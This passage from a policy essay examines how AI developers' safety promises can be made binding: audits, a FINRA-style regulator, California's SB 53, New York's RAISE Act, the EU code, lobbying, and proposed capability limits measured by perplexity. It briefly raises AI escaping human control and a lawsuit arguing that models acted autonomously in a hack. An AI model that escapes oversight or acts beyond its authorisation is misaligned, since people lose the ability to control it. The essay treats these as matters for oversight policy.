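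Enforcement also depends on whether officials want to bring a case. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Investors could also sue. Because Anthropic now sells its shares to the public, they could bring claims under securities law over a materially false statement about its safety practices, particularly if the share price falls when the truth comes out.

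These laws are most useful for making companies describe their current practices honestly, since a company can avoid the risk by promising less.

### Who pays the auditor?

A third-party audit can reveal problems that a company would rather not announce. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. After seeing results for unreleased models and interviewing staff, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding was awkward for Anthropic because it was calling for a slower pace and was about to sell shares.

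However, Anthropic had removed a lot from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but METR warned readers that the missing material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of where it stood. An outside reviewer could therefore reach a view, but Anthropic still controlled what the public saw and whether the threshold counted as crossed.

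Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have another reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may cost them the next contract. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the researchers sent other people to measure again, 59 per cent exceeded it.

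For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. These factories also polluted less, presumably because a bad reading was more likely to reach the regulator.

The experiment is a good argument against letting each developer choose its auditor, a freedom that Cato counts as an advantage of the accord. But it is much less clear how to recheck a judgement that a model is safe than how to recheck the smoke from a chimney, which a second inspector can measure again. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove their financial reason to be lenient, but it would not settle what they should test. The chemical industry's experience with outside certification suggests that auditors also need a demanding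 standard to check against.

California has set up what Mondaq calls the country's first framework for verifying independent AI auditors. Amodei would go further. He wants a government body or government-approved third parties to test and audit the most capable models, and he wants the authorities to be able to block a model whose risks are unacceptable (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

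### An AI version of FINRA

One way to keep the industry's expertise while adding sanctions is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers, who fund it through fees. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm loses its business. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.

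FINRA has this power because a public authority backs it. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself. A similar body for AI would need Congress to make membership compulsory and give a federal agency the commission's role. Developers could then contribute their knowledge of testing without having final authority over the rules.

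The regular meetings under the White House accord could grow into something like this, but for now they are only meetings, and a company that dislikes the standards can stay away, as companies that never signed already do. Compulsory membership would address Cato's concern about new developers, and under a common rulebook each member could be confident that its rivals faced the same costs.

The model has weaknesses. A body that depends on its members for money and staff may come to see things their way. FINRA's examiners missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although they oversaw his brokerage firm. AI also has only a handful of leading developers, compared with thousands of brokers, so a single company could have a lot of influence over the body meant to discipline it.

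### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's safety framework legally binding. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal model use, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

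A developer that ignores its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The attorney general doesn't need to show that the promise affected what anyone bought, which closes an important gap in deception law.

But the developer still decides what the framework requires, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore penalise a company that secretly broke a pause commitment but not one that openly deleted it. The $1 million penalty is also small. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much roughly every 26 minutes. Even if the state caught every breach, a single penalty wouldn't outweigh the profit from releasing a valuable model a week early. The attorney general could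 count several violations, and a public case would be embarrassing, so the deterrent is somewhat larger than the fine.

Companies are beginning to face accusations under SB 53, such as the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's Astra models. According to Duball, a class action over the Hugging Face hack also cites the law to argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility on the grounds that its models acted autonomously. The suit's main claim rests on a computer fraud law.

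New York's RAISE Act is similar and will take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 was much tougher than California's law. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after she and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's.

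### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU combines a voluntary code with binding duties. The AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one accepted way to do so. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta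 must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Developers' legal duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to know how willing the Commission is to use them.

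| Arrangement | Main duty | Outside check | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Set up controls, audits and a board committee | An auditor the company chooses | No reports required | None |
| California's SB 53 | Follow its own published framework | The attorney general, but no compulsory audit | The framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
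| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Follow its own published framework | An office in the state's financial regulator | The framework and reports on models | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, with the code | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The AI Office, often with outside evaluators | Summaries in some cases | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The EU's arrangement comes closest to meeting all the conditions for a binding promise, although the public sees less than in California. All three laws rely heavily on methods that developers first tried voluntarily.

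### Do voluntary promises lead to law or delay it?

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that voluntary promises are a normal stage on the way to regulation. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, which later became a foundation for federal rules. Voluntary adoption lets legislators see which practices work before making them compulsory. Courts can also use common industry practice to decide whether a company took reasonable care, so a promise that most developers keep may raise the legal standard for those that never made it.

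The state laws and the EU code support this argument, because it would have been hard to require frontier safety frameworks before anyone had written one. But aviation had decades to turn good practice into law, as Wildeford acknowledges, and AI may not have that long. Wildeford also doubts that regulators can rely on learning from failures if one failure could be catastrophic.

In Washington, voluntary promises have so far led mostly to more voluntary promises. The Biden administration called its 2023 commitments a bridge to government action, but Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, and Trump opposes one. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, attended the signing of the 2026 accord and has called for voluntary commitments instead of legislation, according to Common Dreams. Congress is also divided and slow, so the promises may not have delayed a law, but they give opponents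 of legislation an alternative to offer.

Developers and governments have sometimes proposed that exchange openly. In November 2023, while negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models underneath AI products, initially without sanctions. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules on such models. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. That August it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

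Companies have a sensible reason to ask for relief from state law, since they don't want to prove the same thing to fifty states. A single strong national standard would be easier to follow and to enforce. But the US had no such standard, so a company that got relief from state law in return for a voluntary agreement would have replaced a legal duty with a promise that no one could enforce.

The rest of the record on lobbying is mixed. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators the government should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category, arguing that the risk depended on how people used them. This exclusion would have left more of the duties with the businesses that build products on the models. OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in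 2024. Anthropic asked for major changes to that bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and endorsed SB 53 the following year.

These disagreements among developers have extended to political spending. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, who gave his own money, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, though its critics dispute how consistently it has supported regulation.

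Judging by this history, the claim that promises prepare the way for law is about half right. The laws in California, New York and the EU took their content from companies' promises, but the promises didn't create the political will to pass them. Several companies that made promises also worked to keep the resulting laws weak.

### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that superintelligence should leave people in charge of their own future. They believe that even an AI that shared human values could escape control if people no longer understood what it was doing.

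OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI can surpass people, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The first limit would concern whether people can still supervise what models do. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI suspended some of its most advanced work in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It points out that a developer that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

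OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests to tell when a model reaches a limit. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The higher the probability it gives to the actual next token, the lower its perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives some figures for the logarithm of perplexity. The last column assumes natural logarithms and shows the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

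| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40 per cent |
| OpenAI's latest models | Below 0.8 | Above 45 per cent |

These small differences came with very large changes in ability. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to choose a safe limit.

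The measure also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier, although later training had made it far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Scores depend on how a company divides text into tokens and which text it tests on. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

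According to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. But if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would have a strong reason to improve their models in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

Even with a better measure, the agreement would be incomplete. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to those that don't. A pact between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law unless the government approved it.

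Amodei's proposal, which appeared the same day, would put the limits in law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. They would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authorities could extend the wait. Mynavi News adds that the authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. States could go beyond the federal rules in many areas, and obeying the rules wouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits.

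This answers the questions about verification and consequences that OpenAI leaves open. Anthropic would also no longer have to slow down alone, so it has a commercial interest in this as well as a public-spirited one. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill could still meet resistance from the White House (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

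### What could regulation cost?

Binding rules can outlast the knowledge they were based on. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose reviews can take four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. AI laws could have similar problems. California and the EU both use the computing power that went into a model to decide which developers face the strictest duties, but developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below their thresholds. California asks a state department to recommend updates to its definitions each year, which helps if the legislature acts on them.

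Rules can also favour the largest companies. A yearly audit that cost $5 million would take 0.025 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion and 5 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. SB 53 mostly avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. Self-regulation doesn't necessarily treat small companies better, since the largest developers signed the White House accord without them.

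Foreign rivals are the hardest problem. If American developers wait 90 days and Chinese ones don't, the law may only change who leads. Amodei writes that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He favours both restricting exports of advanced chips and holding safety talks between the US and China. The two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Chinese state media dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "a response to Chinese competition" but also acknowledged that people could lose control of the technology.

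The objection applies more to some rules than to others. The EU can require any developer that sells there to follow its rules, wherever it is based, so a foreign rival gains no advantage in that market. Publishing a framework, reporting incidents and admitting an auditor also take a developer little time. Rules that stop or delay training could make a developer lose its lead. To adopt those, the US would need either a lead large enough to survive the delay or an agreement with China that each side could verify.
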